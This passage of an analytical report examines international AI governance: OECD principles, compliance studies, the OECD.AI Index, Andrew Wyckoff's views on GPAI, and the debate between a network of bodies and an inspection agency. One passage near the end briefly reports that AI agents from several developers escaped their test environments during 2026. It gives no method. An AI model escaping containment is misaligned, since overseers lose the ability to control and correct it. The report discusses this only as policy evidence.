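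Unlike the Recommendation, the convention can bind the countries that ratify it. Rotenberg (2026), a member of the 2018–19 expert group, counts 45 countries that have signed or ratified it, but those that have only signed are not yet bound by its obligations.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations. The OECD says that NIST used the OECD classification of AI systems and built on the Principles. If so, a company that follows the guidance would examine people, context, data, model and output much as in the table above. NIST's use of the classification does not show how many companies follow the guidance, or whether they build different systems as a result.

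Several governments name the OECD as a source, which is stronger evidence of its influence than a resemblance between texts. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye reported that their national strategies draw on the Principles. Israel and the United Kingdom based their own AI principles on the OECD's, but both sets are non-binding and are left to each sector's regulators to apply.

### Outside checks and the OECD's answer

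Independent studies of compliance are scarce. Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov (2022), in *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report*, scored G20 members on their leaders' promise in Rome to advance the G20 AI Principles. Their teams came from the University of Toronto and a Russian state academy, and the Russian side led the analysis of AI. They looked for "strong" actions, meaning money, laws or new institutions, between November 2021 and October 2022 in each of the five areas that the recommendations to governments cover. Members got a full score for strong action in all five areas and some help for small firms and start-ups, and a partial score for strong action in at least one area.

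Ten members complied fully, nine partially, and South Africa not at all, for an average score of 73 percent. China, the United States and the EU got full scores, while Russia, Canada and Germany got partial scores.

China's result shows a major gap in the method, because the study did not score the five principles that cover matters such as rights, transparency and safety. A government could therefore get full marks while using AI to monitor its critics. Some of the evidence also has little to do with AI. Argentina's full score, for example, rests partly on grants for regional "knowledge economy" projects and general digital innovation.

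The scores allow a rough test of whether countries that signed the OECD text do more. The 13 G20 countries that had adhered to the Recommendation average 77 percent, and the six that had not average 58 percent. But Adherents are also richer on the whole, which may explain some of the gap, and the smaller group's average would move by eight points if one country's score changed by a single step.

CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* covers more of what the G20 study missed by ranking AI policies and practices in 80 countries. Tech Policy Press' *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* reports near-global agreement on transparency, accountability and fairness, and identifies slow implementation and enforcement as the main remaining problem. CAIDP campaigns for stronger AI rules and could be expected to find enforcement weak, but the governments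 that answered the OECD's questionnaire described much the same difficulty.

The OECD has responded to such doubts with more practical guidance and more measurement. By 2024 its online catalogue listed over 700 tools for making AI trustworthy, from software tests to training courses, and the OECD has since published guidance on due diligence for responsible AI. When ministers revised the Recommendation in 2024, they instructed the digital committee to further develop its measurement of AI policies.

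The main result so far is the OECD.AI Index, which the OECD (2026) published in February 2026. It combines 28 indicators into a single measure of how far OECD members have carried out the Recommendation. According to the OECD's technical paper, statisticians make the national data comparable, estimate missing values, put the indicators on a common scale, and then weight and combine them. The index improves on counting initiatives because a government cannot raise its score just by reporting more of them.

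The Index has a different weakness. The OECD presents it as both a measure of national AI capabilities and a way to track implementation, but a rich country with strong universities and plenty of computing power could score well even if its government had never consulted the Recommendation. Like the G20 study, the Index covers only the five recommendations to governments. The closest thing on the observatory's site to a measure of AI companies' conduct is the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework, which the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* lists among its tools. Developers of advanced AI can voluntarily submit reports there on how they reduce risks.

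## Wyckoff on AI risk and on who should govern AI

As a director, Wyckoff spoke for an organisation that cannot act without its members' agreement, and he mostly presented his staff's findings. Since he retired in July 2023, he has written under his own name, usually with co-authors, and has been more candid about which institutions he thinks work.

### What he said as an official

Wyckoff discussed AI's risks at some length in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*. The interview is undated, but its details point to 2022. He said that year's February conference on AI had drawn more than 4,000 registrations. He also called the NIST framework, which came out in January 2023, "forthcoming", and said GPAI had 25 members, compared with 29 in his July 2023 slides.

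Most of the interview is about work. Wyckoff said evidence from the previous ten years did not show an overall fall in jobs or wages in the occupations most exposed to AI. He seemed at least as worried about companies that weren't using AI. Only about 7 to 10 percent of firms had adopted it, and he thought the gap between them and the rest might add to inequality.

Wyckoff worried that workplace monitoring software might classify him as idle if he looked away from his screen to read a report, or misinterpret a pregnant woman's frequent trips to the bathroom. He thought AI could spread human bias or help correct it, but checking for bias requires good data about people, which can conflict with their privacy. He also thought it was unclear who should be accountable for harm. Having a person approve decisions might help, but nobody had settled which employment decisions needed human approval.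 Audits would help only if done carefully, perhaps by independent auditors. Much of this summarised an OECD report, so it reflects his directorate's findings as much as his own opinions.

On regulation, he said that many existing laws already applied to AI but needed enforcing, and that rules should differ by use, as in his examples of a film recommender and a sentencing tool. He wanted governments to use the planned incidents monitor to help set their policies. Wyckoff, who had once run a statistics division, said it was one thing to talk hypothetically about risks and another to "document what is happening out in the field".

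ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Wyckoff discussed it at a conference on AI and democracy in Vienna on 4 July 2023, in his last month as director. His slides, Wyckoff (2023), *Approaches to AI Regulation and Global Governance*, note that ChatGPT gained a million users in five days. He listed some benefits of generative AI, such as assistants in public services and help for endangered languages, and then showed a chart of AI incidents in the news up to April 2023. He concluded from the chart that a growing number of AI systems were causing real harm, which may well have been true, though a count of press reports can't establish it.

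Wyckoff said increasingly powerful models raised "significant policy challenges", and named risks to human rights, privacy, fairness, robustness, security and safety. He quoted the 2019 safety principle as the standard such systems should meet. The rest of the talk was about institutions, mainly the G7, which he thought people underestimated.

In his view, geopolitical shifts had brought the G7's members closer together, and the group included most of the big AI powers outside China. Its structure connected working officials to national leaders. The OECD gave it continuity when the presidency changed hands each year, and allowed seven countries to influence the OECD's 38 members and six candidates. Two of the five advantages on his slide are thus advantages of working with the OECD. He listed one drawback, that the G7 has a "skewed, Western view of the world" and lacks China and the Global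 South. This drawback is serious if the aim is to govern AI globally.

### The lessons of GPAI

Wyckoff knew GPAI firsthand because his directorate had housed it. He told its history in a September 2024 essay for Brookings, *A new institution for governing AI?*, two months after the OECD announced that GPAI would merge with its own AI work.

The idea began as an International Panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, promoted it during their countries' G7 presidencies, in 2018 and 2019 respectively. Wyckoff's own Vienna slides give these dates, but the essay mistakenly puts each presidency a year earlier.

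At the 2019 summit in Biarritz, every G7 member except the United States supported the panel. According to Wyckoff, Canada and France saw it as a check on the American free-market approach. The Americans joined in 2020, partly to influence it and partly to build a coalition to isolate China. The Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change, so the panel became a "partnership". The Americans also supported housing it at the OECD and suggested the OECD AI Principles as its foundation.

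GPAI started with 15 members and soon ran into trouble. Canada and France had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership, and they set up centres in Montreal and Paris to run the working groups and bring the experts together. Other members felt that the two founders controlled the work, and neither those members nor the OECD had a clear way to contribute.

The two centres also made GPAI hard to fund, because governments find it nearly impossible to give money to another government's institution. Countries had joined expecting contributions to be minimal, voluntary or in kind. Staff came and went, and the work lost its early momentum.

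Wyckoff thinks the confusion over GPAI's mission may have done the most damage. The experts believed they would be recommending policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted from the outset that policy recommendations were a job for officials with formal mandates, at places like the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should supply practical tools. The experts grew frustrated and produced little useful work. Wyckoff does credit Canadian and French diplomacy with nearly doubling GPAI's membership to 29 in four years.

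Under the merger, GPAI keeps its name and the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance joins it. GPAI's experts join the OECD's network. Membership dues and voluntary contributions to particular projects fund the merged body, which has 44 member countries, six of them new to the OECD's AI work.

Wyckoff concludes from this history that any new international body on AI would need at least 5 to 7 million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. He does not show how he arrived at the figure, which is about a quarter to a third of what his old directorate spent each year on all its subjects. That would pay for analysts and meetings but hardly for inspectors with powers to enter AI laboratories.

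Wyckoff is judging his former employer, and his account is very favorable to it. He attributes the failures mostly to Canada and France, while he credits the OECD with a "proven track record" and says the merger "will address these problems". He doesn't consider whether the OECD, as GPAI's host, could have dealt with the shortage of money sooner. His explanation is still believable because it relies on ordinary administrative problems that would have hampered any host, but a Canadian or French official might give a different account.

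In the essay, Wyckoff advised the United Nations, which was about to decide on its own role in AI, to bring existing bodies together rather than build a new one. The UN nevertheless created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing Wyckoff co-wrote with four others, describes the results. The panel's chairs refused to recommend policies, which should spare the panel a quarrel over its mission like GPAI's. But its mandate lasts three years, not five, and the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting.

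### A network or an agency

Wyckoff developed his argument against new central bodies in a February 2025 paper with three co-authors from a forum on AI co-operation run by Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) calls efforts to consolidate AI governance "premature and ill-suited" to the technology. All four signed the paper, so outsiders cannot tell which parts are Wyckoff's. It cites his GPAI essay and repeats the wrong years for the Canadian and French presidencies.

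The four start from how little anyone knows about advanced AI. Developers don't fully understand their own models and were surprised by how well they write computer code. A model can also change after release when other people train it further. They argue that no single government or agency could keep up, so many bodies should share the work. The G7 can start an initiative, the OECD can develop it, safety institutes can test models, and standards organisations can settle technical details. If one body stalls, others carry on, much as internet traffic takes another route when a cable breaks. Overlap is useful because it lets governments try several approaches and see which succeed.

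Their main example is the G7's Hiroshima Process, which Japan launched in 2023 in response to ChatGPT. The White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers, and the G7 turned them into a code of conduct. About 50 other governments then supported the code, and the OECD built the reporting framework for it.

The comparison with the internet is weaker than it looks. Network operators have a reason to follow the internet's technical protocols, because ignoring them cuts an operator off, whereas an AI developer that ignores a safety rule may save time and money. The authors partly concede this, accepting that AI raises much broader public questions than internet addresses do and that engineers had to add security and privacy to the internet afterwards.

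The rival proposal is a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for one in May 2023, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, took up the idea at the Security Council that July. The case for it is that a dangerous AI system built in one country could harm people everywhere, and a voluntary code restrains only those who choose to follow it, so somebody must be able to inspect the most powerful systems and demand changes. The OpenAI proposal covered projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, so such an agency could exist alongside a network that handles everything else.

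So far the network has been faster. The G7 had its code by the time Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. The UN promised a dialogue on AI in its 2024 Global Digital Compact, then took 22 months to hold the first meeting. But agreeing on a text quickly doesn't necessarily change what developers do quickly. The UN's scientific panel found that the software tasks AI agents can handle double in size every four to seven months. At that rate, they would double one and a half to almost three times in eleven months. An agency would take years to create, but its inspectors could then act without negotiating a new text each time.

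Enforcement is the network's weak point. Companies follow the Hiroshima code voluntarily and report on themselves. Tanner and colleagues note that the G7 leaders' texts of June 2026 did not mention the Hiroshima Process, although ministers had updated its reporting framework a month earlier. The same month, an American executive order invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release, but ruled out compulsory licensing. The EU has binding rules but has postponed those for high-risk systems by 16 months. Kerry and his co-authors leave much of the response to national law and don't explain what the network would do about a country or company that refused to co-operate. An agency could in principle have stronger powers, but governments would have to grant them and admit foreign inspectors to laboratories they consider vital to national security.

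The rivalry between the United States and China is a problem for both designs. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent, so an agency without them would have little to inspect. Kerry and colleagues recognise that UN bodies can achieve only limited co-operation between the two countries, and they say that any limits on military AI must start with an agreement between them.

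Networks can operate without China, but then they risk splitting in two. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI (2026), lists ten members of the international network of AI testing institutes, and China is not among them. China is setting up its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026.

The two powers have made more progress by talking directly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that they agreed in May 2026 to hold a dialogue between governments on AI. By November they were working on a formal dialogue and an emergency channel for incidents, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*. This fits the 2025 paper's prediction that co-operation would begin with a few countries and a narrow subject. Such a dialogue would also be a necessary first step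 towards an inspection agency. The network is the more realistic plan for most AI policy, but it provides no way to deal with a powerful developer that refuses to comply. For that case, Guterres and OpenAI's founders have the better argument.

Wyckoff's joint work of 2026 keeps to the network position. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) restates it and summarises a discussion in which participants counted the OECD AI Principles and definition among the closest things to a "universal anchor" for other rules. This was a friendly audience. According to Brookings, the forum's officials come from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, all of which belong to the OECD, take part in its work or have signed the Recommendation. The forum's rules keep speakers anonymous, so none of the remarks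 can be credited to Wyckoff, even one in the August briefing that closely resembles his advice of 2024, that the UN should act like the conductor of an orchestra.

### Dangers that have not happened yet

Wyckoff has written little about the most extreme risks of advanced AI. The 2025 paper mentions that AI that predicts protein shapes could help make biological weapons as well as medicines. Its only comment on existential risk is that some countries with AI associate the technology with that risk, while most countries with little AI see going without it as the existential risk. A search found no statement of Wyckoff's own view on whether AI could escape human control or whether developers should slow down.

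The OECD itself has looked further ahead. Wyckoff's Vienna slides list "AI futures" among the subjects OECD experts were discussing. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023) describes a group of 54 experts with three chairs, including Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who directs a centre on keeping AI compatible with human interests. The group is evidence that the OECD took the long term seriously, but not of Wyckoff's opinions.

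His preference for recorded incidents over hypothetical risks has advantages. Governments can use the record to see which kinds of system cause harm and concentrate on those. The record can also include events in which nobody was hurt, because the OECD's definition of a hazard includes near misses. During 2026, AI agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI escaped from their developers' test environments. Those escapes are now on record, though many officials would have called them a hypothetical risk a few years earlier.

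But some dangers may give little or no warning of this kind. Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé explain the difficulty in a December 2026 OECD post, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, which gives their own views and not the organisation's. Officials normally assess a risk by estimating how likely an event is and how bad it would be. With new AI systems they often can't estimate either with confidence, because there is little history, the systems change quickly, and behaviour in tests does not always predict behaviour in use. Régis and her co-authors call this uncertainty rather than risk. For example, experts know that AI can help with some cyberattacks but not how much more frequent or damaging it will make attacks across an economy.

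More data on past incidents would only partly solve this. The share of firms using AI rose from 8.7 percent in 2023 to 20.2 percent in 2025, so even a complete record from Wyckoff's time would cover a period when far fewer businesses used it. Waiting for better evidence is also risky because, as the UN panel warned, it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

Régis and her co-authors recommend a guide by three researchers, which proposes making society less vulnerable, limiting how far harm can spread, and keeping the ability to change course. For instance, a hospital that keeps offline copies of its records is better protected against a cyberattack, whether or not AI is involved and without anyone having to predict the attack. Such measures are less convincing against a harm too large or fast to contain, such as an engineered epidemic. In such cases, a government would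 have to restrict a dangerous capability before the first incident, based only on tests and expert judgement.

Wyckoff's two main positions share this weakness. Incident records inform policy only after something has gone wrong, and the 2025 paper proposes a network that can respond rapidly to risks "as they emerge". Both work well for biased hiring software or intrusive monitoring at work, where governments can correct mistakes and compensate the people affected, but not if the first serious incident does irreversible damage.
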